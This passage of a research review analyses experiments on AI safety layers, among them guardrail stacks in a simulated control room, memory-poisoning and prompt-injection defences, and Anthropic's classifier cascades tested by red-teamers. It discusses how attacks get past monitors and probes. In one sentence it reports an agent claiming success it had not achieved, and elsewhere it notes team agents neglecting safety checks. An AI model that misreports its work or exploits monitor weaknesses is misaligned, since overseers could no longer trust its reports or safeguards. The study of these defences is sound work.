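Model judges gave mixed results on the same material. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, and the small Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Several of these models could answer most of the questions correctly before the debate, so debate could add little. Carro and colleagues instructed models to start from a general belief about the topic, which was true for half of the judges and false for the rest. With these instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50.3% to 60.1% and Claude Sonnet 4 didn't improve.

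Carro and colleagues limited debaters to 100 words per speech, so a three-round debate had at most 600 words, but they did not set a reading time. They describe no control group that spent the same time in another way, and participants were not allowed to look anything up. The result shows that people can learn from a debate, but not whether they would have learned more by using a search engine for the same amount of time.

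Carro and colleagues sorted participants who had read the same debate into groups of three and counted their votes. The majority was right 62.5% of the time. In a separate experiment, participants discussed the debate for three to ten minutes, and accuracy stayed at about 62%. Independent voting is therefore a sensible first use of extra reviewers, and discussion should replace it only if shown to work better.

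### Matching reviewers' minutes

Few studies of debate or critique fix the reviewer's time. The closest is the second of two experiments in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025). In it, 106 paid freelancers each judged 48 two-option questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer, knew that such answers were usually but not always right, and then had about 20 minutes per question for online research. Half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4.

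The list didn't help. Freelancers with it were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. GPT-4 itself was right on 75% of the questions, so accepting every answer unread would have done as well as 20 minutes of work. The time limit was a target rather than a strict cap, and reviewers could stop early once they were sure. But both groups had the same target and web access, so the experiment comes close to an equal-budget ablation of the list.

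In their other experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 192 participants question a model freely, after first showing half of them a model's arguments for both possible answers. The arguments made no significant difference overall, but they helped when the model's own answer was wrong. Participants spent a median of about seven minutes per question, but the experiment did not hold time equal between the groups.

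Cost is one likely reason for the shortage of such studies. At $17.50 per question, the freelancers' basic pay alone came to about $89,000.

A matched test of debate would give every reviewer the same number of minutes per case and a search tool, and vary only the other material they receive. One group would get just the answer, another the answer and one critique, and a third the full debate. At 240 words a minute, a 600-word debate takes two and a half minutes to read and a 100-word critique takes 25 seconds. In a five-minute slot, reviewers who read only the critique have about two more minutes for checking, so the test would show whether reading the rest of the debate helps more than that extra checking.

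The experimenter should enforce the limit with a timer and record how long each reviewer takes. Training time counts too, since learning to follow a debate may take longer than learning to read a critique. The results should include the score for accepting every answer, which takes no reviewer time, and should be reported separately for cases where the model was right and cases where it was wrong.

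Giving each method equal minutes per case is a fair comparison only if there is time to review every case. Suppose a team has 600 minutes a day and one answer in ten is wrong. Reading only the answer takes two minutes and catches 60% of the wrong ones, while reading it with a debate takes five minutes and catches 75%. If 300 answers arrive each day, the team can read all of them without debates and catch 18 of the 30 wrong ones, or read 120 with debates and catch nine. If only 120 arrive, the team has five minutes for each, and debate should be compared with a five-minute review that uses a search tool.

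## Experiments that switch safety layers on and off

Critics and debaters help a judge reach a single verdict. Many safety pipelines also stack separate layers, each of which can stop a harmful request on its own. Most experiments on these stacks are removal ablations.

### The arithmetic of layered defences

The usual argument for layers is multiplication. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks and fail independently, together they miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. But an attack that fools one layer often fools the other too, especially if both use the same model or read the same text. Let *r* be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they miss exactly the same attacks. The share that gets past both is

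0.1² + *r* × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.01 + 0.09*r*

At *r* = 0.5, the pair misses 5.5%, more than five times the rate for independent layers. For layers with different miss rates *p* and *q*, the pair's miss rate is *pq* + *r*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)).

The developer could instead spend the second layer's money on the first, for instance on a larger model. Suppose this would cut the first layer's miss rate to 5%. The pair is then the better buy only if its miss rate, 0.01 + 0.09*r*, is below 0.05, which requires a correlation *r* below about 0.44. Two layers that look impressive under the independence assumption can easily do worse than one good layer, so the developer has to measure *r*.

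False alarms reduce the pair's advantage. If each layer flags 1% of harmless cases and the two rarely flag the same ones, the pair flags nearly 2%. To keep the total at 1%, each layer needs a stricter threshold for flagging, at which it might miss 14% of attacks instead of 10%. At *r* = 0.5, the pair would then miss 8% of attacks, two percentage points fewer than a single layer, for twice the spending.

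### Ten guardrails in a simulated control room

*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested safety layers in a simulated nuclear control room. Five agents, all running the same language model, operate the plant while an attacker sends them messages over up to ten turns. An attack succeeds if the plant loses one of six critical safety functions, such as removing heat from the core. The simulator determines this from the plant's state, so scoring doesn't require a model to classify text as harmful.

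The experimenters can switch on ten optional guardrail layers. One requires a second agent to agree to major actions, another requires the agents to cite a procedure, and a third limits how many messages a sender may submit. Even with all ten off, the plant keeps some protection, because fixed rules still classify every action and a simulated human console must approve the important ones. The experimenters can also remove the safety advisor, which is one of the five agents.

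Lee and colleagues tested two models under all eight combinations of starting condition, guardrails and advisor (a full factorial design), with 72 attack sessions per model in each combination. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Starting condition | Safety advisor | GPT-5.4-mini, guardrails off | GPT-5.4-mini, all ten on | Claude Haiku 4.5, guardrails off | Claude Haiku 4.5, all ten on |
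|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | Yes | 18.1% | 1.4% | 33.3% | 43.1% |
| Normal operation | No | 26.4% | 20.8% | 38.2% | 33.3% |
| Coolant leak | Yes | 40.3% | 29.2% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Coolant leak | No | 23.6% | 29.2% | 40.8% | 44.4% |

With the advisor present, the full stack cut attack success against GPT-5.4-mini by 16.7 points in normal operation and by 11.1 points during a leak. In normal operation, the same stack raised attack success against Claude Haiku 4.5 by 9.8 points. (The paper's text places the 11.1-point cut in the leak setting without an advisor, but its results show a 5.6-point rise there.) Averaged over the four settings, the stack lowered attack success by 6.9 points for GPT-5.4-mini and raised it by 2.1 points for Claude Haiku 4.5.

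Lee and colleagues conclude that a guardrail stack can help one model and harm another. The benefit is well supported in one setting, where successful attacks on GPT-5.4-mini fell from 13 to 1, but the harm is not well supported. Successful attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 24 to 31 out of 72 sessions in each condition (33.3% to 43.1%), and the 95% confidence interval for that change runs from about −6 to +26 percentage points. The average rise of 2.1 points is also smaller than its margin of error. The data do support the finding that the large benefit for GPT-5.4-mini in that setting did not carry over to Claude Haiku 4.5. Lee and colleagues used a single random seed and ask for repeated runs before anyone relies on the largest effects.

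Their explanation is that the guardrails act on structured output, such as a formal action request or a cited procedure. Claude Haiku 4.5 more often wrote its harmful turns as ordinary prose, which the guardrails can't classify. This would explain why the stack did little for that model, but not why it should make things worse. The safety advisor's reliability also depended on the language model it ran on. In the logs, it approved many of the attackers' requests when it ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and vetoed them on GPT-5.4-mini.

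The design also shows how two layers can depend on each other. For GPT-5.4-mini in normal operation, the advisor alone lowered attack success from 26.4% to 18.1%, and the guardrails alone lowered it to 20.8%. If each had stopped the same proportion of attacks when combined, about 14% would have succeeded, but only 1.4% did. Some of this extra reduction was probably built in, because one of the ten guardrails is a veto channel for the advisor and does nothing without one. But during a leak, adding the advisor without the guardrails raised attack success from 23.6% to 40.3%. Over all four settings, the advisor lowered attack success by about three points for either model, which is within the noise. Testing only normal operation with guardrails would have made the advisor look indispensable for GPT-5.4-mini and dangerous for Claude Haiku 4.5.

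In the on-off comparison, the attacker wrote new messages against each model, so the difference between the models partly reflects the attacker's luck. To remove that luck, Lee and colleagues also replayed 149 fixed attack sessions against the two original models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, and two others, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3.5-35B. Between 8.7% and 12.1% of the sessions succeeded against each model. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best of the four, although attacks in the first experiment had succeeded much more often against it than against GPT-5.4-mini (37.5% against 23.7% overall). The replay can't repeat the on-off test because each attack ran only under the guardrail setting it was written for.

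Fifty sessions beat at least one of the four models, 37 of them beat exactly one, and none beat all four. These counts give an average correlation of about 0.07 between two models' failures, close to the independence that the argument for layers assumes. Lee and colleagues suggest a panel of different models that acts only when all of them agree. Such a panel would have stopped every attack in the set.

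The low correlation may be partly due to the fixed attacks. The attacker wrote some of the sessions against one defender, adapting each message to its replies. Messages fitted to one model's weaknesses will often fail against another, so the models' failures look less correlated than they would if the attacker could adapt to the whole panel. The panel would also cost about four times as much as one model, and requiring unanimity would block harmless actions too. The experiment did not include a fair baseline, which would be either one model that checks each action four times or one stronger model, at the same rate of blocked harmless actions.

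### What layers cost when nobody attacks

Most of an agent's traffic is harmless, so a safety layer's drawbacks in everyday use matter as much as its performance under attack. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured those drawbacks for four defences against memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants text that an agent stores and later treats as fact. The study included no attacks. The agent read the first 150 turns of five long conversations and answered 255 questions about them, three times under each condition.

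| Defence | What it checks | What it blocked | Change in accuracy (points) | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitisation | Each turn, for eight suspicious text patterns | 0 of 2,250 turns | +0.7 | 0% |
| Provenance | Whether each turn came from the user | 0 of 2,250 turns | +0.8 | 0% |
| Anomaly detection | Each turn, with a model call | 9 of 2,250 turns | +4.7 | 1.5% |
| Reranker | Each retrieved memory, with a model call | 169 of 7,650 memories | +0.6 | 3.0% |
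| All four | All of these | 9 turns and 101 memories | +4.7 | 4.5% |

No defence lowered accuracy measurably, alone or in the stack, but the margins of error were between 2.4 and 4.6 points, so a loss of a point or two could have gone unnoticed. Bhowmik doesn't count the gain of 4.7 points as a benefit either, because blocking a turn changes which memories the agent extracts from later turns, and this shifts the score by chance. The provenance check, an accidental placebo, shows how large these chance shifts can be. It could never fire, because the conversations don't record where a turn came from, yet accuracy on one conversation rose by nine points with the check switched on.

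Some mistakes also don't show up in the accuracy figures. The reranker withheld at least one memory from 14.9% of the questions. In an audit of 50 dropped memories, only two drops were justified and 26 removed something relevant to the question, though only three of those 26 turned a right answer into a wrong one. The same reranker could do real damage in a task where every missing fact matters. Other defences have disrupted harmless work far more. Bhowmik cites an earlier test of prompt-injection defences in which a detector's false alarms cut the share of ordinary tasks that GPT-4o completed from 69.0% to 41.5%.

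The stack adds only 4.5% to the tokens, so giving the undefended agent the same token budget would hardly change the comparison. But the reranker makes ten separate calls for every question. In one run through the five conversations, the stack adds 3,300 calls to the about 1,000 that the agent needs for its own work. An operator limited by delay or by the number of requests might reject the stack.

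Switching a layer on doesn't guarantee that the layer is working, or that nothing else has changed. In Bhowmik's stack, each defence wraps around the next one. The reranker was built to access the memory store directly, so it crashed on every question when another defence sat between them. Bhowmik fixed this before the reported runs. Had the reranker failed silently, the stack would have produced a plausible score with one layer missing. Other errors were silent. In an earlier version, a check whose model call kept failing let the content through. That version also reported that the reranker lowered accuracy by 4.4 points, but the reranker run had used a different model from the baseline to answer the questions. The change of model accounted for 2.9 of those points, and the other 1.5 were within the noise. An on-off test should therefore log which model answered each call and how many verdicts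 each layer gave.

### Layers in front of other safeguards

Maiorano (2026), in *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors*, studied a programming tutor whose students try to make it give them complete solutions. The four layers of its defense pipeline match text patterns, check the output's format, isolate the student's code from the instructions, and detect repeated attempts within a session. The test set contained 369 attempts and 111 harmless questions. Maiorano compared the full pipeline with its first layer alone and with two ready-made systems, Meta's small classifier Prompt Guard and Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails, which calls a large language model.

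| Defence | Attempts that got through | False-alarm rate | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer only | 69.7% | 0% | 0.03 ms |
| Full pipeline | 46.3% | 0% | 2.5 ms |
| Prompt Guard, threshold 0.031 | 38.5% | 3.6% | 74 ms |
| Prompt Guard, threshold 0.05 | 40.7% | 0% | about 74 ms |
| Prompt Guard, threshold 0.10 | 48.0% | 0% | about 74 ms |
| NeMo Guardrails, balanced | 0% | 16.2% | 1,471 ms |
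| NeMo Guardrails, permissive | 2.4% | 0% | about 1,700 ms |

The added layers stopped 86 more attempts than the first layer did, far more than chance would explain. The fourth layer contributed nothing to this gain, because it detects repeated attempts and every test was a single message.

A single classifier, Prompt Guard, let fewer attempts through than the pipeline at a threshold of 0.05, also without a false alarm. This result needs some caution because 0.05 is the best choice only in hindsight. Maiorano had set the threshold at 0.031 using separate data, and at 0.10 the classifier did slightly worse than the pipeline. Still, their results are similar enough that the pipeline's main advantage is speed. A tutor that can wait nearly two seconds would do much better with the permissive version of NeMo Guardrails.

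The study's cost table lists $12.50 per 1,000 questions for NeMo Guardrails and $0.00 for both the pipeline and Prompt Guard, but the zeros exclude the cost of local computing. If the test machine rented for $2 an hour and was always busy, Prompt Guard, which handles 13 questions a second, would cost about 4 cents per 1,000 questions. The pipeline, which handles 400 a second, would cost about 0.14 cents. The table therefore omits a roughly thirtyfold difference in cost, though both would cost far less than NeMo Guardrails.

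A more serious problem is that the pipeline may have been redundant. Maiorano sent the 171 attempts that got past it on to the tutor. The model provider's own filter rejected 71, and the tutor refused or redirected the other 100, so no student would have received a solution. Maiorano takes this as evidence for defence in depth. But the 198 attempts that the pipeline blocked never went to the tutor, which might have refused them all too. If so, removing the pipeline would have changed nothing for the students. Experimenters should measure a layer's effect at the end of the system, where the harm would occur, as well as at the layer itself.

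Sohail and Haider (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, found a similar overlap in business software. Their layers show an agent only the actions that the user is allowed to take, check each request before it runs, and ask for confirmation when a request is ambiguous. With some of the layers disabled, the application's own permission checks still caught most violations. They missed two errors, both changes to the wrong record by a user who had permission to change it. The agent also finished fewer tasks without the layers, 17 of 25 instead of 23. Sohail and Haider attribute this to the layers' error messages, which the model could use to correct its mistakes. Without the layers, the agent retried blindly or reported success that it hadn't achieved. With 25 tasks the difference could be chance, but it suggests that a safety layer can sometimes save more work than it adds.

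### Teams that check one another

Multiplying miss rates assumes that each layer checks as carefully alongside other layers as it does alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) report that agents in a team were less likely than agents working alone to check for safety problems in the system as a whole, and more likely to ignore problems or treat them as someone else's responsibility. Suppose a checker misses 10% of problems when working alone, but adding a second checker raises each one's miss rate to 30%. Even if their failures are independent, the two together still miss 9%, so the second checker barely reduces the overall miss rate.

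Naming one agent as safety lead made the teams as safe as a single agent, and so did having a coordinating agent publish a document of safety requirements. Having the agents criticise one another's work or coordinate in a group chat did not reliably do so. The safety gap between teams and single agents did not clearly shrink with more capable models. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on another.

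In a removal ablation, the safety lead would get full credit, since the team does worse without one. But adding a safety lead only brought the team back to the level of a single agent, the simpler system. An operator who needs a team for other reasons should certainly appoint a safety lead. If the operator is considering a team for the sake of safety, the team needs to do better than a single agent, which may well be cheaper.

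### An ablation that asks about extra calls

*SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) raises the question of budget directly. Its pipeline grades how dangerous a model's answer to a harmful scientific question is by scoring whether someone could act on the answer and how much it adds to what is already public. For the first score, it writes a checklist of ten requirements and compares the answer with each. For the second, it extracts up to ten claims from the answer and searches the web to see how easily someone could find them. A reviewing model then settles each score.

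Li and colleagues tested whether the gain over a plain judge came from this design or merely from more context and model calls. They removed the web search, then the breakdown into a checklist and claims, along with the later stages that depend on it. The table shows agreement with experts on 173 answers, measured by a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the judge throughout.

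| Version | Can someone act on it? | Does it add to public knowledge? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain judge | 0.548 | 0.397 |
| Search only | 0.634 | 0.608 |
| Breakdown only | 0.697 | 0.524 |
| Full pipeline | 0.764 | 0.722 |

Both components help, and each helps most where one would expect. Their gains are nearly additive, with a slight overlap. On the first score, search alone adds 0.086 and the breakdown alone adds 0.149, for a sum of 0.235, while the full pipeline adds 0.216. On the second, the separate gains sum to 0.338 and the full pipeline adds 0.325. Li and colleagues call the combined gain super-additive, meaning larger than the sum of the separate gains, but it is smaller on both scores.

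The ablation doesn't show whether the pipeline's gains come from its extra model calls. The full pipeline uses six calls and six to ten searches per answer, and no version gives the plain judge six calls and averages its scores. Two other results make that explanation less likely. The search-only version makes a single judgment for each score, and it still improved the second score by 0.211. Repeated calls without search probably couldn't match that gain, because they wouldn't give the judge any information from the web. And when the pipeline ran on the much smaller Qwen3.5-35B, it reached 0.742 on both scores, well above the plain judge on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Li and colleagues give no prices, but using a stronger model as the plain judge evidently isn't enough to match the pipeline.

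### Why so few experiments return the savings

None of these studies is an equal-budget ablation, which is understandable because switching a layer off takes one line of configuration, while an equal-budget variant requires someone to design and tune an alternative. Still, each alternative in this table would have been feasible.

| Study | What the experimenters removed | What the budget could have bought instead |
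|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | The safety advisor | A second check by the senior operator before each major action |
| Bhowmik | The two model-based memory checks | One check that also sees the question and the original message |
| Maiorano | Every layer after the text patterns | More patterns in Portuguese, where 73.5% of attempts got through, against 25.1% in English |
| Li and colleagues | Search, or the breakdown into parts | Several plain judgments, averaged |

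Another reason is that many layers take almost no compute to run. Removing a text filter or a fixed rule frees too little compute to matter, so when the budget is measured in compute, a removal ablation gives nearly the same result as an equal-budget one. The main burdens of such a layer are engineers' time and false alarms, which few experimenters record for each layer.

As first screens, these experiments still show whether a layer does anything for one model and one set of attacks.

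### Moving and merging instead of removing

Engineers who design self-driving cars also have to decide whether spare sensors and computers are worth their cost. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (Ferreira and Fallahi, 2026) models a car that must handle faults without a human driver. Its 18 components are eight sensors and pairs or larger groups of computers, networks, power supplies, and steering and braking units. A design passes only if every function the car still needs keeps a minimum level of performance after each possible fault, both overall and in each of four directions. The method then looks for the cheapest design that passes, which reverses an equal-budget comparison by fixing the safety requirement instead of the budget.

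Ferreira and Fallahi could remove only the rear camera, and only if the car was allowed to make an emergency stop after certain sensor faults instead of driving on. They then tried to remove components two at a time, and all 612 cases failed. An engineer would conclude from these results that nearly every part is essential.

More removals worked when the rest of the design could adapt. Turning a sensor to face another way made 18 removals possible that had failed before. Merging two sensors of the same type, with one taking over at least half of the other's function, made 112 possible. These are counts of combinations of a design and a rule for handling faults, so the number of different sensors involved is much smaller. The best design merged the rear laser scanner into the front one and saved about 5.5% of the lifetime cost.

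All the figures come from an invented car with assumed performance values, and the merging results depend on the assumption that one sensor can do much of another's work. Ferreira and Fallahi don't claim that a real car could do without these parts. But their model shows why a component can look essential in a removal ablation even when another component could easily take over its function.

The same may be true of a filter or critic in a language-model pipeline. If removing the critic lets more attacks through, the experimenter can try adding the critic's instructions to the monitor's prompt before concluding that the system needs a separate call. But when a merged layer fails, both functions fail, a disadvantage that Ferreira and Fallahi include in their model. In a pipeline, this means that failures of the two checks have a correlation of 1, so the merged version is justified only if it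 has a lower miss rate or a lower price.

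## Evidence from classifiers built for deployed models

A company that screens every request to a commercial model pays to run each added component on millions of requests, so developers have good reason to measure what their safeguards cost. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which guards its Claude models with classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes four versions of this safeguard and reports each one's computing cost, refusal rate and performance against paid red-teamers. The classifiers are called constitutional because a model writes their training data from a "constitution", a set of rules about allowed and forbidden content.

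The most elaborate of the four versions is also by far the cheapest, so an operator only has to ask whether it provides less protection than the simpler ones.

### Four versions of one safeguard

The oldest version uses two classifiers, one that checks only the prompt and one that checks only the answer. The next version replaces both with a single exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the prompt while the model is still writing. It uses 50% more compute because a larger model now checks the answers.

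The third version is a cascade. A small exchange classifier, which uses about a third as much compute as the main one, screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to the main classifier. In the final version, which Anthropic calls production-grade, a probe replaces the small classifier. For exchanges the probe passes on, the system combines the two scores, giving the probe a weight of 0.55 and the main classifier 0.45.

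| System | Relative compute | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 red-team queries | Refusals in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe cascade (production-grade) | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

A vulnerability counts as serious if one attack gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer scoring at least half as high as an unguarded model's.

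Anthropic says in its summary that the final version adds about 1% to the compute used by Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first published classifiers, and that refusals of harmless queries fell by 87%. That fall is from 0.38% in the first published system to 0.05%. The version in the top row of the table is a later reimplementation that refused only 0.073%, and the fall from that rate is about a third. The probe cascade also refuses more often than the two versions before it.

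### What a cascade costs

If the first stage costs *c*₁ per request, the second stage costs *c*₂, and the first stage escalates a share *f* of the traffic, the average cost is

*C* = *c*₁ + *f* × *c*₂

Set the cost of the main classifier at 1. In the two-stage cascade, the small classifier costs about 1/3 and escalates about 10% of traffic, so

*C* = 0.333 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433

The first stage accounts for 0.333/0.433, or 77%, of this, which is the share that Cunningham and colleagues report. The probe costs almost nothing and escalates about 5.5%, so

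*C* ≈ 0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055

That is about an eighth of 0.433, which again agrees with the paper (27.8 against 3.5).

By the formula, a better small classifier could not have achieved this saving, because a first stage that uses a third of the second's compute can never reduce the total by more than a factor of three, however little it escalates. With a probe as the first stage, total compute is almost proportional to *f*, the escalated share, which also makes it less predictable. If *f* doubled, the probe cascade's compute would double, while the older cascade's would rise by only 23%.

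Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe reading all the layers of Gemma 3 27B needs only about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion, some 21,000 times as many.

Only part of the saving came from the architecture. The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the previous exchange classifier, but Anthropic had also moved to a newer main classifier and a more efficient way of running it. According to the paper, the updated classifier alone gave a threefold saving, which leaves a factor of 1.8 for the cascade. (The formula predicts 2.3, so the published inputs are probably rounded.) The fair baseline for the production system is therefore a single exchange classifier built on the newer model, which would be at about 50 on the table's scale. The probe cascade saves a factor of about 14 against that baseline,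 compared with 43 against the old exchange classifier. The difference comes from improvements that a simple system could also have used.

### Whether the cheaper system is also stronger

Cunningham and colleagues describe the production system as the most robust of the four. Its rate of serious vulnerabilities is 3.7 times lower than that of the separate classifiers, but the rates are based on very few events. The paper gives no confidence intervals. The intervals and probabilities below are new calculations from its counts, using exact Poisson limits.

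| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per 1,000 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.0100 to 0.0320 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0088 | 0.0011 to 0.0320 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.0029 to 0.0205 |
| Probe cascade | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.0281 |

All four intervals overlap. For a direct comparison of the oldest system with the newest, take the 14 vulnerabilities that red-teamers found in the two together. The newest received 22.2% of the queries. If both systems were equally robust, each vulnerability would have a 22.2% chance of falling to the newest, and the chance that it would get one or none is

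0.778¹⁴ + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778¹³ ≈ 0.03 + 0.12 = 0.15

A one-sided *p*-value of 0.15 is weak evidence that the newest system has a lower rate of serious vulnerabilities than the old one. At the old system's rate, 198,000 queries would have turned up 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, and they turned up one. The newest system's true rate could be anywhere from under 1% of the old system's rate to 1.8 times that rate.

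The paper also stresses that no red-teamer found a universal jailbreak (an attack that works on all eight questions) in the production system. Red-teamers found four in the separate classifiers over 695,000 queries. At that rate, 198,000 queries would contain none about a third of the time. The bounty programme found none in the two-stage cascade either, but expert red-teamers outside the programme found some using automated tools and a lot of effort.

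For an operator choosing between the two cascades, the important comparison is between one vulnerability in 198,000 queries and five in 569,000. The probe cascade's saving is beyond doubt, so it would be the better choice if it were no more vulnerable than the older cascade. These counts can't show that, because they are compatible with the probe cascade having five times the older one's vulnerability rate.

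The counts give a little more evidence about the exchange classifier. All three later systems read prompt and answer together, and they had a combined eight serious vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the separate classifiers (one-sided *p* ≈ 0.045). Nobody planned this grouping before seeing the results, so it is at best suggestive evidence that the improvement came from the change in what the classifier reads rather than from later changes in how the system is arranged.

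Poisson intervals are probably too narrow here as well, because they assume that every query has the same small, independent chance of success. But a red-teamer works on one idea for many hours (the only serious attack on the production system took 30 hours) and sends many related queries, so there are far fewer independent attempts than queries.

Several other things changed between the versions:

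| System | Protected model | Classifiers built on | Red-teaming rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Haiku 3.5 and a smaller internal model | Original |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Haiku 3.5 | Original |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Haiku 4.5 and a model a third its size | Revised |
| Probe cascade | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | A probe and Claude Haiku 4.5 | Revised |

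Cunningham and colleagues argue that the choice of protected model matters little, because earlier work found that the classifiers largely determine the whole system's robustness. The rule changes are harder to dismiss. The revised rules raised the top bounty to $35,000, paid more for universal attacks and less for partial ones, and replaced four of the eight questions. Red-teamers also received practice questions with their marking schemes, which should have made them more effective. But they no longer had to spend credits on each query. If that led them to send more casual queries, the rate per query would fall without any change in the safeguard.

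The refusal rates also differed. Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds for a 0.1% refusal rate on a public collection of conversations (for the two-stage cascade, only the main classifier was set this way), but in production the systems' refusal rates ranged from 0.036% to 0.073%. How many refusals to accept is a policy choice. For its later model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic gave the cybersecurity classifiers a wider "safety margin" than before, which blocks more harmless requests but gives more confidence that harmful ones are blocked. Anyone comparing attack rates across model generations would need to correct for this change.

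### Why a probe adds more than a second classifier

A test on stored attacks gives better evidence for the probe. Cunningham and colleagues ran several classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, all by people whose exchanges had never been used for training. They set the threshold for each classifier or combination so that it refused 0.1% of the same public conversations, which gave them all an equal false-alarm budget.

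On its own, the probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks, fewer than the small screening classifier and nearly as few as the main one, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging the probe's score with the main classifier's gave the best result, clearly better than averaging the main classifier's score with the small one's.

This comparison is close to an equal-budget ablation, except that the baseline used more compute. If the main classifier uses 1 unit of compute, the two-classifier baseline uses 1.33 and the classifier with a probe uses about 1. The classifier with a probe performed better, so extra compute can't explain the gain.

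The likely explanation is that the probe makes different mistakes from the main classifier. If two scores have errors of the same size with correlation ρ, averaging the scores leaves (1 + ρ)/2 of the error variance. At ρ = 0.9 this is 95%, so the second score hardly helps, and at ρ = 0.5 it is 75%. On the stored attacks, the probe's ranking of the exchanges agreed less with the main classifier's ranking than the small classifier's did. Both external classifiers are language models that read the text of the exchange. The probe reads the activations of a different and much larger model, the protected Claude Sonnet 4, as it processes the same text.

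Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each pair on the test set itself, which makes any pair look somewhat better than it would on new attacks. Both pairs had this advantage, and equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe and the main classifier, so the ranking of the pairs is probably right. The bias affects the comparison with single classifiers more, because a single classifier has no weight to tune.

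On the same stored attacks, a probe cascade outperformed the main classifier alone with a hundredth of the compute, which means it escalated about 1% of exchanges. The saving is smaller in production, where the system escalates 5.5% of exchanges and uses about one-eighteenth of the compute needed to run the main classifier on all of them.

The paper also contains removal ablations of the probe. The probe averages its score at each point over neighbouring tokens, and its training gives most weight to the tokens where it is most confident of harm. Removing either feature or reading fewer layers let more attacks through. These features add almost no compute when the probe runs, so a removal ablation is enough here.

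### Measuring whether safeguards fail together

A correlation between two safeguards' errors can be misleading, because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others regardless of the safeguard. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) measured how much this matters. They protected Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023, with seven safeguards, including a guard model, two single-layer probes and a filter for unlikely text. An automated attacker was run against each safeguard separately, searching for a prompt that would beat it for each of 100 harmful requests. They then correlated the safeguards' lists of requests on which the attacker had succeeded.

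Pairwise correlations (excluding the guard model) ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. No pair was distinguishable from the 0.62 correlation between two runs of the same attack with no safeguard in place, so these figures are weak evidence of shared weakness. Adjusting for how easy each request was on the unprotected model reduced the average correlation from 0.585 to 0.171.

Experimenters who measure error correlation should therefore include this control or, like Cunningham and colleagues, compare pairs on the same cases. In their test, case difficulty affects both pairs, so the difference in error correlation between the pairs is still informative.

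The results for individual safeguards are a reason not to assume that every added layer is worth its cost. The guard model cut attack success from 74% to 3%. Another safeguard, which queries the model on several scrambled copies of the prompt, cut it to 65%, and the other five made no measurable difference. Together, the seven safeguards wrongly flagged 83% of harmless test prompts, compared with the 60% predicted from their separate false-alarm rates. The guard model was also less effective against a second type of automated attack, which succeeded 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search budget.

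Alotaibi and Ahmed's results conflict with Anthropic's argument that a model's internal activations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its output. Their probe on a middle layer caught 89% of plainly worded harmful requests but none of the prompts that the attacker had optimised against it. On the better-aligned Llama-2-7b, it caught 49% of the optimised prompts.

The probes differ a great deal. Anthropic's reads every layer, was trained on far more examples, and has a second classifier behind it. The attackers differ too, since the automated one could check hundreds of candidate prompts per request against the probe's exact output. Anthropic's red-teamers attacked the whole system, which is the right test for an operator, but with only one serious success recorded, it can't show how well the probe itself would withstand automated search. Testing that would require an attacker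 to optimise directly against the probe cascade and, with the same effort, against the main classifier alone.

### Probes against small classifiers

An earlier study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025), compared many low-compute monitors for prompts about biological weapons. They were separate classifiers of four smaller sizes, probes on the protected model, and a copy of the protected model with only its last layer retrained. The retrained copy shares all the earlier layers with the original, so it adds about one layer of computation.

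| Monitor | Cost, as a share of the protected model | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Extra-small classifier | 0.6% | Below the moving-average probe |
| Small classifier | 2% | Below the moving-average probe |
| Medium classifier | 9% | Above the moving-average probe |
| Large classifier | 25% | About level with one retrained layer |
| Probe with a moving average | 0.1% | Between small and medium |
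| One retrained layer | 4.25% | About level with the large classifier |

The compute figures for the probe and the retrained layer are illustrative, because the real ones would reveal details of Anthropic's models. Only a large error in these figures would change the result. An operator gets a better monitor by reusing the protected model's computation than by spending the same compute on a small separate classifier.

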